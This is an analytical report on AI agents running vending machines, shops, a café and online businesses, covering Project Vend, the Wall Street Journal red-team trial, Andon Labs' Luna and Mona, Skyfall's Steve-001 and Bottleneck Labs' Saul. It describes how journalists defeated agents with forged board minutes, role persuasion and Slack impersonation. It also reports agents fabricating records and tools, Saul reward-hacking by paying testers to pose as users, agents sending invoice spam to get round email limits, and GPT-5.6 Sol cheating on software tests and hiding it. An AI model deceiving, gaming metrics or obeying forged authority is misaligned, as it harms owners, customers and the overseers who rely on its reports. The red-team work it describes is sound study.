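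Petersson suspects that long conversations made this worse. As the agents talked, their own messages filled the context window and crowded out information about the business, and both gradually went back to acting like the agreeable assistants they had been trained to be. They sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours when left alone overnight. Andon Labs' report on seven office machines describes a chief executive agent, probably Seymour, that was waiting for staff to handle some refunds. After half an hour without a reply, it was writing in capitals about a "nuclear" payment crisis and creating large numbers of useless notes and tasks.

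Anthropic eventually curbed the night-time conversations with firmer instructions. It concluded that Seymour, the AI chief executive, was badly calibrated, not that businesses don't need chief executives. A different model in the role might have caught more, but Anthropic's report does not describe testing one. The purchase costs in the inventory system were a more reliable check than Seymour because customers could not negotiate them down.

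### Onions, a security guard and an election

Phase two made Claudius better at dealing with honest customers. Its reactions to unusual proposals were still poor.

A product engineer asked whether the shop would agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour responded enthusiastically and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January. If the market price was above $0.65, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was below, the engineer would pay the shop. At $0.80 a pound, the shop would owe $60. Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, a US law that bans such contracts, and Seymour cancelled the plan. Even without the law, this was a bad deal for a snack shop, because it would have been betting on onion prices without charging for the risk.

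When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although it had no way of knowing who they were. It then tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone and that its offer was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius replied that the chief executive would need to approve the hire anyway.

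Andon Labs had asked Claudius to hold a vote on a name for the new chief executive agent. One participant persuaded Claudius that Tim Cook, then Apple's boss, had reported that all of Apple's employees supported a particular name, and Claudius credited that name with 164,000 votes. Claudius later confused choosing a name with choosing a chief executive, and announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job. Anthropic reports that the project's overseers had to take back control and give it to Seymour.

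A human stopped each of these plans. It also helped that Anthropic had not given Claudius the authority to sign an employment contract or pay for the onions. Andon Labs describes a similar near miss at one of its office machines. Somebody copied an Andon Labs employee's name and profile on Slack and convinced the agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could see only display names, so it could not tell the two accounts apart. It placed no order because a person still had to approve the final purchase.

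### The Wall Street Journal trial

By late 2025 Anthropic's staff were losing interest in tricking Claudius. The company wanted to test the system in a hostile setting it did not control, so it lent it to the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom for three weeks. Joanna Stern, a journalist there, described the trial in an article that *To Vima* republished.

The machine was a cabinet with a fridge and a touch screen but no sensors or locks, and customers paid on the honor system. Stern loaded the goods and recorded what was inside, so Claudius depended on humans for nearly everything it knew about its stock. Claudius started with $1,000 and could make purchases of up to $80 on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. The journalists tested the phase one setup with Sonnet 3.7, then a phase two setup with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour as chief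 executive.

Claudius kept to the rules while only a handful of people could talk to it. Then Stern opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, took more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It declared an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All" and gave its stock away. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was breaking an office rule, which he had invented, and had to stop charging. Claudius cut all prices to zero. It also approved a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so a person presumably approved that purchase too.

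Stern put the loss at more than $1,000 by this point. Slashdot put it at hundreds of dollars in its headline. The difference may be the PlayStation, which the newsroom returned.

Seymour ended the free offer when the second version started, and for a while Claudius turned down price cuts and special requests. Long then produced a forged document describing the business as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newsroom. Long also produced forged minutes in which a board suspended Seymour's powers and all profit-making sales. Claudius passed these on to Seymour, who accepted them after some discussion, and everything became free again.

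Stern considered the trial a complete disaster. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, considered it a list of things to fix, and told Stern that earlier models would have done much worse. Both views are reasonable, because Stern and Graham were answering different questions. The trial was an exercise in **red teaming**, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, and it showed that determined people could defeat both versions. It didn't measure how often ordinary customers would do so, since few people would send 140 messages to get a free snack. An AI operator with valuable stock would attract fraudsters, though, who would have more to gain than the journalists did and would need no technical skill to produce a forgery like Long's.

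The trial is weaker evidence about whether the second version was an improvement, because the model and the management structure changed at the same time and Long had already practised on the first version. Graham also said that the model had fewer guardrails than the Claude that customers use, so the commercial model might have held out longer.

### Project Vend in 2026

Project Vend continued after the December report, though Anthropic has not published a third phase. Backlund told Latent Space that the agents had moved to the latest Sonnet model and now divided the work sensibly. Seymour developed new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius dealt with daily requests. Claudius also quoted too-low prices less often, so it had less need for a strict manager. One of the interviewers described the business as profitable. The agents could now buy from Amazon through a browser, but they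 still sometimes failed to coordinate. In one case, Seymour ordered Claudius to leave a purchase alone just as Claudius was completing it.

In June 2026 Petersson told Lichtenberg that after six months the office machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that he doubted humans could do much better. This is a large claim, made without sales figures by someone whose company builds such systems.

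A trial with Fortune's staff before that interview had more mixed results. About 25 editors and reporters asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference, and immediately tried to break it. Vendo refused to buy firearms and marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery that presented a request as official. That is encouraging after the *Journal*'s forged board minutes, but the two tests were not equivalent, because the Fortune staff asked for things that a model might refuse for other reasons. Vendo did worse at buying the supplies. Dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it, and it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

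Petersson told Latent Space that most of the leading AI labs now have a vending machine running some version of Claudius. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Andon Labs began offering outsiders Pion, the platform behind its AI-run businesses. Access was through a waiting list.

### Did helpfulness cause the failures?

Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's problems came from its training as a helpful assistant. According to the phase two report, the agent made decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Andon Labs reached the same view after watching models from several developers run office shops.

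The pattern of errors supports this explanation. The discounts, gifts and refunds nearly all favoured whoever was asking, whereas random mistakes would have favoured the shop about as often as the customer. At one of Andon Labs' machines, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of that credit. It had also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. When somebody asked whether these offers were financially viable, the agent calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 in return for $40, and asked Andon Labs for guidance. It could do the sums but had not done them while a customer was waiting for it to agree. Andon Labs found more generally that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped it stick to that goal.

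Other developers' models behaved similarly. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 insisted that it had a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts and described it in detail, though no such tool existed. A smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, invented a four-person pricing team and a safety inspection report when asked about them. Andon Labs thinks that nearly all the deception it found was making things up to please somebody, though it admits that deception is hard to tell apart from ordinary hallucination.

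Helpfulness training is a good explanation for the giveaways, but memory and missing information probably account for much of the rest of Claudius's mistakes. A shopkeeper eager to please would have accepted $100 for the Irn-Bru, which would have made both the customer and the shop better off. Nobody wanted Claudius to invent a payment account or accuse Andon Labs' staff of unprofessional behaviour. The onion contract resulted partly from a gap in legal knowledge, and the $5 MacBooks depended on a flaw in the scaffold. To explain the collapse at the *Journal*, Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals and rules as messages piled up in the context window. That would fit the way its resistance wore down over a long conversation.

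A proper test would run the same shop with two models that differed only in this training. Phase two was not such a test because the model, tools and instructions all changed. Newer models offer a rougher comparison. Petersson thinks they act less like assistants because developers now make heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record on Vending-Bench while fabricating supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The model was clearly not too eager to please its customers, but they were simulated and could not plead with it the way a colleague on Slack can.

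In its first report, Anthropic proposed using reinforcement learning to reward sound business decisions and discourage selling metal cubes at a loss. An agent rewarded only for profit could increase its reward by refusing bad discounts or keeping money it owed to customers.

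## An AI manager with employees, suppliers and permits

Claudius offered an Anthropic employee a job as a security guard, and a colleague had to point out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Andon Labs gave its next agents much more freedom. Luna runs Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood, and Mona runs Andon Café, the Stockholm coffee shop. Both opened to the public in April 2026. The agents do most of a shop manager's work away from the counter. They arrange utilities and permits, order stock, recruit staff, draw up rotas and deal with employees who turn up late.

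### What each agent received

Andon Labs' founders signed a three-year lease on the San Francisco shop and gave Luna $100,000, a company card, internet access and a short instruction to open a store and make a profit. Blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes the launch post, which says the company then let Luna "do whatever it wanted with it". The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Mona also received a lease, but its budget was only $21,000.

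Each name refers to several agents. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that acts as a chief executive, with others under it for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. The Next Web reports that Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8. One outlet may be wrong, or Andon Labs may have upgraded Luna between April and August, in which case two different models made the shop's mistakes.

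Luna chooses and manages the shop's staff, but Andon Labs is their legal employer. The company guarantees their pay so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Lukas Petersson has also said the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision.

Neither business had reported a profit by late summer 2026. The café was still open in May, and in August Andon Labs published a study of the first four months at both places. A reporter from the news site SFGATE found the shop open in September but without customers, according to Slashdot. There appear to be no later reports of either business closing, and none confirming that they were still open in December.

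### A day's work

Thirteen days after the shop opened, Luna replied to sceptics on the technology forum Hacker News. The post, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, describes dozens of decisions a day about suppliers, prices, orders, staff schedules, the website and social media. That week Luna had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreed to sell local artists' work and changed employees' shifts, all without asking a human first. When a checkout tool broke, it reported the problem to the "Board", apparently its name for the people above it at Andon Labs. It also contacts them when it lacks a tool or is unsure about strategy.

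Luna has access to the bank account and the sales and stock records. It communicates by email, Slack and phone, and can see the shop through security cameras. Staff do the physical work. In April, attendants such as the store lead, Felix Johnson, were greeting customers and restocking the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

The post is weak evidence of how independent Luna was. Someone on the forum asked for logs showing which decisions humans had made, and Luna replied with a few examples it chose itself. Claudius once recorded a meeting that never happened, so outsiders have good reason to want the logs.

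Customers pay by picking up a wired blue telephone and talking to Luna. In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work on digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, tried to buy two mugs this way, but Luna was offline. The employee in the shop could not accept cash, a card or a payment app, because nobody had authorised the staff to do so. Torous and Noorily then spent about two weeks trying to buy the mugs by email. Payment links failed, Luna's instructions contradicted one another, some messages got no reply, and the mugs arrived broken.

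Any shop's systems can fail for an afternoon, but leaving the staff with no way to sell anything while Luna was unavailable was a more serious mistake. Human managers go on holiday and fall ill, so they usually decide in advance what their staff may do without them. Luna, or whoever at Andon Labs designed the checkout, hadn't done this.

Pulse's *Inside the Stockholm Cafe Managed Entirely by Gemini* reports that Mona, the café's AI manager, messages the baristas at all hours, ignoring their "right to disconnect" from work. An agent doesn't get tired or go home, so it has no routine of its own to remind it that a barista is probably asleep. Andon Labs could fix this in the scaffold by holding non-urgent messages until the next shift.

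### Utilities, permits and a painter

Both agents were fairly good at setting up a business. Mona secured the café's utilities and permits. Luna set up the shop's internet, security system and rubbish collection but struggled with some permits, according to *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, an automated news summary.

These jobs suit an agent because they mostly consist of filling in forms and exchanging emails, and they have a definite end, such as when the internet works or the permit arrives. The official or company at the other end also checks the application and sends it back if something is missing, so the agent finds out about many of its mistakes. Catching mistakes this way takes up other people's time, and a permit shows only that the application was acceptable in the end.

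Hiring a painter for the shopfront went worse. Luna picked a painter in Afghanistan, apparently because it chose the wrong entry near the top of an alphabetical list of locations on Yelp, a site for finding local businesses. This mistake is easy to make in a long menu, but a person would probably have noticed the painter's address before trying to book the job.

Luna also failed to keep the shop's logo consistent. The logo is a moon face, and every version Luna produced for the merchandise and the mural was slightly different. If it asked an image generator for a new picture each time, some variation was inevitable, and reusing one saved file would have prevented it.

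### Choosing and ordering stock

Luna stocked the shop with books, candles, prints, games and branded merchandise. The books include Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is about the dangers of AI. Axios thought the shop looked like any other boutique with mediocre home decor, and Slashdot said in its headline on the September visit that the shop sold "nothing useful". These judgments are matters of taste, but they suggest that Luna could put together a plausible shop without knowing much about what people in the neighbourhood wanted to buy.

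The consignment arrangement with local artists was one of Luna's better ideas. The artist owns the work until a customer buys it, so a new shop can fill its walls without paying for pieces that don't sell.

Luna's orders for ordinary supplies were less careful. It bought 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on the shop floor. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentioned large, unnecessary orders within two weeks of the opening.

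Mona had the same weakness in a business where food goes off. During the first week of stocktaking, it ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes this account from Andon Labs' own post about the café. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. PC Gamer's *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop* reports that Mona also kept getting the bread order wrong.

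Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista whom Mona hired, put the agent's strangest purchases on shelves behind the counter as a "wall of shame" that customers could see. The shelves were also a fairly good record of the agent's errors. He told AFP that "ordering isn't really her strong suit", according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*.

Forgetting may explain the 3,000 rubber gloves, but it explains the eggs less well. Mona may have forgotten that the café had no stove, or may never have had a list of the equipment. But even after the staff told it, it suggested using the oven without working out what would happen to an egg in that oven. The canned tomatoes were a similar error. Mona correctly noticed that fresh tomatoes were spoiling, but chose a replacement that would make a bad sandwich. Better notes would help prevent orders like the gloves, but the food orders also needed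 somebody who knew the kitchen.

### Recruiting

Luna began with the brand and the stock, and later decided that it needed people to open the shop every day. Andon Labs employees worked the first shifts, according to Good Morning America. Claw Times gives a different order of events, in which Luna wrote a job description and posted it on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist within five minutes of starting. Claw Times reports more than 100 applications, and both outlets report that Luna interviewed about 20 people.

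Luna interviewed applicants in calls of five to 15 minutes and offered some of them a job after one call. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. The decision was reasonable, but perhaps slightly surprising because Luna usually gave people what they asked for.

Fortune mentions two full-time workers on Luna's staff, and a part-time employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that Luna had hired three people before the dismissal. Mona recruited its baristas much as Luna did, by posting advertisements, screening applications, interviewing by phone and making offers.

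The agents handled the administrative side of hiring well. Both businesses found people to serve customers, and neither agent needed a human to conduct the interviews. It's harder to say whether the agents chose well. One of Luna's hires was chronically late, but three people are far too few to judge a recruiter by, and human managers also hire people who don't work out. The later search for a replacement is more informative because Andon Labs tested the same decision on several models.

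### Rotas, leave and lateness

Luna lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened. It had no record of who was due to work, so it emailed every employee to ask somebody to come in. Petersson called this ironic because the shop most needed to be ready that day. A human manager can also forget a rota, but would probably have a copy to check.

In the four-month study of both businesses, a more consistent problem was the agents' leniency with employees. Luna and Mona approved all 26 requests for time off. Seven of these came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the shop closed, according to LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026). Employees were late 27 times, and each time the agent told them not to worry. The agents also paid above the market rate and raised their offers when anyone asked. One agent offered to send an employee some of its own money through the payment app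 Venmo, although it had none and had no Venmo account.

Approving every request can harm the person who makes it. An employee who was saving for a car asked to work every day in May, and Luna agreed. LobsterBlog describes this as a breach of California labour law. TechFeed says only that the state may require higher pay for a seventh consecutive day and that Andon Labs, as the employer, would be liable for any violation. Either way, Luna should have checked the rules first. It later wrote, "I was optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one." This describes the mistake well, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour may be just a plausible story.

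The agent lost the rota through a memory failure, but that doesn't explain why it approved every leave request, since it could see each one when it agreed. A manager who never refuses time off will eventually leave the shop unstaffed. The same habit of saying yes led Claudius to give discounts to customers.

Luna's staff did not necessarily admire its leniency. The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires called the work "the easiest job I've ever had" and Luna "a damn near non-entity", and was more worried about its failure to run the shop profitably. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers found having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting". Leniency also shifts work onto colleagues, who have to cover for anyone who is late or away.

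### The dismissal

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire one of its employees, and said this was the first such case it knew of. The dismissal probably took place in July. Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, called it an early glimpse of life under an AI boss.

Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before it hired the employee. Under the handbook's lateness policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a written warning, and further violations could lead to dismissal (Goryachev, 2026, *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule*). The employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, including one worked alone, when the shop opened 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. The employee also bought personal snacks with the company card, ignored some instructions and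 left the shop floor without permission.

Luna did nothing decisive about this for months. Then an Andon Labs staff member asked it to search its memory thoroughly for its own guidelines and consider whether the employee was still right for the job. Luna found the handbook but at first recommended only a warning. The Andon Labs staff member told it that there had already been several formal conversations, including a written warning. Luna then reviewed the whole history, listed the lateness, misuse of the card, ignored instructions and general unreliability, and recommended dismissal. As an alternative, it proposed a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan.

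People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation, accepted it and carried it out. Luna had advised that a human carry it out in a conversation.

Accounts of the earlier warnings differ. The Next Web reports that Luna had been giving progressive warnings and arranging extra training for months. Goryachev writes that it let every late shift pass without a warning, and the four-month study also found none. The accounts would be compatible if the warnings came after the period the study covered, or if a human at the company gave them. If Luna had given the warnings itself, it forgot them as well as the handbook, because a human had to tell it that the warnings existed. If it never gave any, its main fault was reluctance to confront anybody.

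LobsterBlog goes further and argues that the decision was really a human one, because Luna agreed to the dismissal only after the staff member had made clear which outcome the company wanted. The criticism has some force, because asking whether an employee is "still a good fit" after 17 late arrivals is a leading question, and language models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* also describes an agent that moved from a warning to dismissal under further prompting. However, the staff member's second message also revealed that the employee had already received a written warning, and a human manager who learned this would be right to change the recommendation too.

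Andon Labs acknowledges that Luna "needed a nudge from us" to reach a decision. Petersson said that a human boss "would probably fire them much sooner", and saw no sign in the experiment that an AI would treat the employee more harshly. His comparison is a guess, since no human manager ran a matching shop. It is likely a good one, because the handbook called for a written warning after three late arrivals and few managers would wait for 17 late arrivals.

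The delay may not have been kind to the employee. An employee who hears "no worries" after each late arrival may reasonably conclude that the rule no longer applies, and then lose the job for being late. Petersson answered that the policy had been clearly stated. A warning in the first month would have been fairer than months of silence or a sudden dismissal, and would have given the employee a chance to improve.

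### Why the agents lose track of things

By the time the employee was regularly late, Luna's handbook had "disappeared" from its working memory (Employment Practices Solutions, *What Happens When AI is in Charge?*, 2026), because newer emails, messages and orders had pushed the handbook out of the context window.

To use an old record, an agent must save it outside the context window, search for it later, and then find everything relevant and apply it correctly. Luna had saved the handbook, which was still there when Andon Labs asked for it, but went months without searching for it. When it did search, it found the rule but apparently missed the earlier warnings, which is why its first recommendation was too mild.

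The second step is hard because an agent that has lost a record has also lost any sign that the record exists. A human manager who wrote a rule about lateness will probably remember it when someone walks in an hour late. Luna received a message that an employee was running late, replied pleasantly and moved on to the next message. Nothing in the message prompted it to check whether it had a policy on lateness. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs considers this typical and says current agents follow direct instructions well but are poor at continuing to use what they know over long periods and at acting without a prompt.

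The same mechanism would explain the lost rota. To avoid buying surplus gloves, Mona would also have needed to search its past purchases before ordering.

Much of this could be fixed easily by not relying on the agent to remember. The scaffold could include the handbook's main rules in the text that the model receives each time, as Claudius's later inventory system always displayed what each item had cost. This takes up space in the context window, so it works only for the most important rules. A short program could also count late arrivals after each shift and alert Luna when there had been three within 30 days. The shop had been open for roughly four months, so 17 late arrivals would have triggered the alert however they were spread out. Goryachev suggests a more general version, a regular report of every policy that nobody has enforced recently.

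An alert would have notified Luna of the problem early, but Luna might still not have acted. Luna recorded the six late arrivals itself, so it didn't lack information about those. Acting also required giving an unwelcome answer, and Luna's record on leave requests suggests that it often avoided doing that.

### Would a newer model have acted sooner?

Andon Labs ran the dismissal case three times on each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, and TechFeed reports that the more capable models tended to do so more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it, and Andon Labs didn't explain why. In another test, the much older GPT-4o, which had a reputation for flattering its users, chose dismissal in only 20 percent of runs.

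This result is some evidence that Luna was not simply agreeing with its human prompter. If agreeableness were the main reason for the decision, GPT-4o should have been among the models most likely to recommend dismissal, but it usually didn't. However, GPT-4o's agreeableness may have favored the employee rather than Andon Labs, and three runs per model is a small sample.

The replays also leave out the hardest part of the original case, which was noticing that there was a decision to make. Luna had to notice this while running the shop, but the replays gave the models the situation and asked for a decision. A model could recommend dismissal in every replay and still run a shop for months without looking at its handbook. To test whether newer models would notice, Andon Labs would have to leave them in charge of staff for several months, or simulate those months in full. Judging by the original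 Vending-Bench results, a larger memory might not be enough to solve this problem.

Andon Labs tested how several newer models treat staff by giving them scenarios in which the interests of employees and the business conflict. GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, sided with the employee 63 percent of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74 percent of the time. LobsterBlog rightly points out that we can't judge from these figures which model would be the better boss, since a good manager's answer would depend on the case. Petersson is worried about the longer term. He told TIME that developers are increasingly training models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and that if such models can also fire people, "maybe this is a future humans don't want to live in".

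The search for a replacement showed that the newer models could still be too lenient in hiring. Luna found an applicant with several warning signs, including frequent job changes. Andon Labs gave the models the application 21 times, and they recommended hiring the person every time. They interpreted the job changes as a sign of broad experience. When the company reminded them of what the last employee had done, they decided in 18 of the 21 runs to check the applicant's references first.

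Luna then tried to contact the referees but could not reach any. It gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended an offer, as the models did in 17 of 21 replays. So the reminder made the models more careful for one step, but most of them dropped the requirement when the referees could not be reached. Andon Labs then made one successful reference check a condition of the job. Luna could not obtain one, so the applicant was not hired.

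## Pilots in online business and trade

Luna and Mona depend on people to open the door, make the coffee and unpack deliveries, so when one of their businesses does badly, it can be hard to tell how much the agent is at fault. This is easier to judge in an online business, because an agent can write the software, answer customers, buy advertising and take payments without any physical help. Skyfall AI, Bottleneck Labs and Anthropic have each run a trial of this kind, and nearly all the published figures come from the companies themselves.

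### Three businesses run by Steve

In July 2026 Skyfall AI planned to spend up to $1 million on one small online company, put its AI in charge and double the company's revenue within six months. According to BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada*, Skyfall was looking for "micro-B2B-SaaS" businesses, tiny firms that sell software subscriptions to other firms. By 9 November it had bought three digital businesses, and a network of agents called Steve-001 was running them.

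The early results are mixed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that monthly revenue had risen by 127.7 percent at one business but was still about 3 percent below its level at purchase at another. Steve-001 had run the third for only a week, too short a time to judge the results.

The first business passed Skyfall's July target well within the six months. But the target was for a single business, and Skyfall now has three chances to reach it, so the results of the other two matter just as much. The starting point is also unclear. Skyfall AI's press release puts the growth at 2.3 times "over the last quarter" but says Steve has been in charge for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over. The percentage also doesn't show how large the business is, since going from $1,000 a month to $2,277 is growth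 of 127.7 percent.

The second business may have done better than the 3 percent drop suggests. Skyfall says the business's revenue had been falling for five years, it was losing many customers, and for a time it had no new paying users. Revenue has now stabilised. If revenue had been shrinking by 2 percent a month before the sale, two more months of the same decline would have left it about 4 percent down, so a 3 percent drop would be a slight improvement.

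Steve also has less authority than Skyfall first proposed. The July plan left humans only the legal and regulatory duties, but a human owner now sets the goals and approves the most important decisions. Before Steve acts, software called a policy engine checks the type of decision, its cost and its effect on customers. It then allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, requires approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner could let Steve issue refunds of up to $30 and require approval for larger ones. Skyfall still describes the businesses as running autonomously, but the revenue figures reflect the owner's decisions as well as Steve's.

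Steve could be easier to evaluate because it forecasts the effects of its actions, using a program that links customers, product use, revenue and costs. For example, it might compare a cheap advertising campaign that brings many visitors with a more expensive one aimed at likely buyers, and later check its forecast against actual sales. An accurate forecast recorded in advance is better evidence of understanding than a rise in revenue, which may have many causes. Skyfall plans public dashboards that show each business's goals, metrics and decisions. If they also include the forecasts, outsiders will be able to see how often Steve was right.

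### Agents that hand the same task back and forth

During a routine website update at one of Skyfall's businesses, a growth agent asked an engineering agent to put the new version online. The engineering agent handed the job straight back, and the two kept passing it between them without either taking responsibility. One of them also lacked the access to make the change.

Each handover could have been reasonable on its own. An agent that can't update a website should give the job to one that can, and an agent that receives somebody else's job should return it. But neither agent took the returned task as a sign that something was wrong. Two employees would probably have noticed by the third round and talked to each other or asked their manager.

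Steve then changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles disagreements between agents. This determines who owns a task, but it solves the access problem only if the coordinator knows which agent has the right permissions, or can grant them. A simpler safeguard would be a counter that alerts a human whenever a task has been passed between agents three times.

Adding a coordinator doesn't always help. Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive in Anthropic's pilot, granted most of Claudius's requests for leniency. Breaking a deadlock is easier than judging such requests, because the repeated handovers are easy to see in the record and almost any decision is better than none. Steve's coordinator would face a problem more like Seymour's if two agents disagreed about whether an advertising campaign was worth the money.

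Steve itself wrote the fix. Skyfall says the policy engine keeps such changes within the owner's limits. But the engine applies both the owner's rules and rules that Steve has learnt, in a fixed order. If a learnt rule ever ranked above the owner's $30 limit on refunds, Steve could loosen its own mandate. An owner therefore needs to review rule changes as carefully as large payments.

### Twenty-four hours with GPT-5.6 Sol

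Bottleneck Labs gave its agent much more freedom but much less time. The agent, named Saul, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and was in charge of GutCheck, an iPhone diary for people with irritable bowel syndrome. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports in its headline that the model "Lied, Spammed, and Lost $447". The balance of Saul's accounts fell by only $99.50, so the other $347.50 was presumably the cost of running the model.

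Saul began well by checking the cash, revenue, users and subscriptions and finding several parts of the app to improve. With only a day available, it sensibly decided that finding users was a better use of its time than engineering. But it could not carry out this plan because bot detectors kept it off Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors prevented it from advertising through Apple or Meta.

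Saul ordered 50 testers for $99.50 from TestFi, a service that supplies app testers, to raise the user count. It also set up the campaign to encourage the testers to pay for GutCheck, so the business would have been paying people to become its customers. Bottleneck Labs calls this reward hacking, or scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure is supposed to track. It is also the main deception in the company's account, because the new users would have made the app look more popular than it was.

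Paying TestFi took hours. Saul created a virtual card but couldn't retrieve its security code because the bank's system was broken. Saul then tried the card it already had, but its login had expired and it signed back in with the wrong email address. Finally, it persuaded TestFi by email to accept a bank transfer. The 24 hours ran out just as TestFi was about to send the app to the testers, so probably none of the five users GutCheck gained came from the purchase.

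Saul meanwhile sent large numbers of emails to people who had tried a test version of the app. It emailed Jeffrey Roberts, who founded a support group for patients, and asked permission to promote GutCheck on the group's forum. Roberts agreed, and when a bot check stopped Saul from posting, he agreed to post the message himself. In the last 12 hours Saul changed the price six times, starting with a discounted $4.99 a year and ending with free. It also lost three hours, without ever noticing, when Chrome used up the computer's memory and the machine restarted.

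The trial removed the need for physical help, but Saul still faced other outside obstacles, including broken payment systems and bot checks. These account for some of Saul's failure to grow the business, but not for Saul's decision to respond with mass emails and a plan to buy users.

### How far the instructions were to blame

Saul's mandate, in shortened form, was "Grow this business as much as possible, now." According to the full instructions, which 褚 (2026) gives in *GPT-5.6当老板*, this was the company's last review, and the company would close for good unless revenue and users grew significantly. Neither money left in the bank nor results after the deadline would count.

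Under these terms, Saul had no reason to save money, so any purchase that might add a user looked worthwhile. Repeated price changes and unwanted emails damage a company's reputation, but most of that damage would come after the deadline. Some of the readers 褚 quotes compared the arrangement to a department that spends its whole budget for fear of getting less next year. They thought buying users was rational under such rules.

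Another reader replied that Saul could have said the goal was impossible and refused. The objection is fair, because Saul's instructions did not include deceiving anyone. The reviewers were supposed to judge whether the app deserved to survive, and installs by users Saul had paid would not have helped them do that.

GPT-5.6 Sol also appears to cheat when no business is at stake. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested it on software tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that it had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model. It exploited flaws in the testing software, extracted hidden answers, and tried to conceal what it had done. METR (2026) discloses that OpenAI had to approve the evaluation before publication. OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate the cheating.

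The later trial of seven models helps a little to separate the two causes. The prompt Bottleneck Labs published for that trial, "Make as much money as you can, starting now", contains no threat of closure. Qwen 3.8 still behaved worse than Saul had. When email services limited its messages, it sent 50 invoices to strangers because the payment company Stripe would deliver them by email. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was "a legitimate sales action". Grok 4.5 got around its own email limit the same way.

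GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also in that trial, started more mildly. It sent 20 messages offering to repair companies' web pages, got no replies and moved on to buying exposure. Most of the agents slept more than half the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Saul had less chance to rest during the GutCheck trial because the scaffold regularly told it to continue.

The instructions probably made Saul's conduct worse, but they don't explain all of it. The two trials also differed in length and in the kind of business, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt. Bottleneck Labs could measure that effect by giving the same model the same app several times, with and without the threat of closure. Ten runs at $447 each would cost less than $5,000.

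Organisers can also forbid the worst conduct. Faisal reports that Andon Labs banned cold outreach in Make Me a Million-Bench. Such a ban spares strangers the spam but rules out a cheap way of finding customers. Andon Labs' own list records two sales and a $503 loss for Same Day Funeral Programs. Even a good human founder would struggle to build a profitable company in three days, so these results are weak evidence of what the same agents could do in six months.

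### Claude agents trading for 69 people

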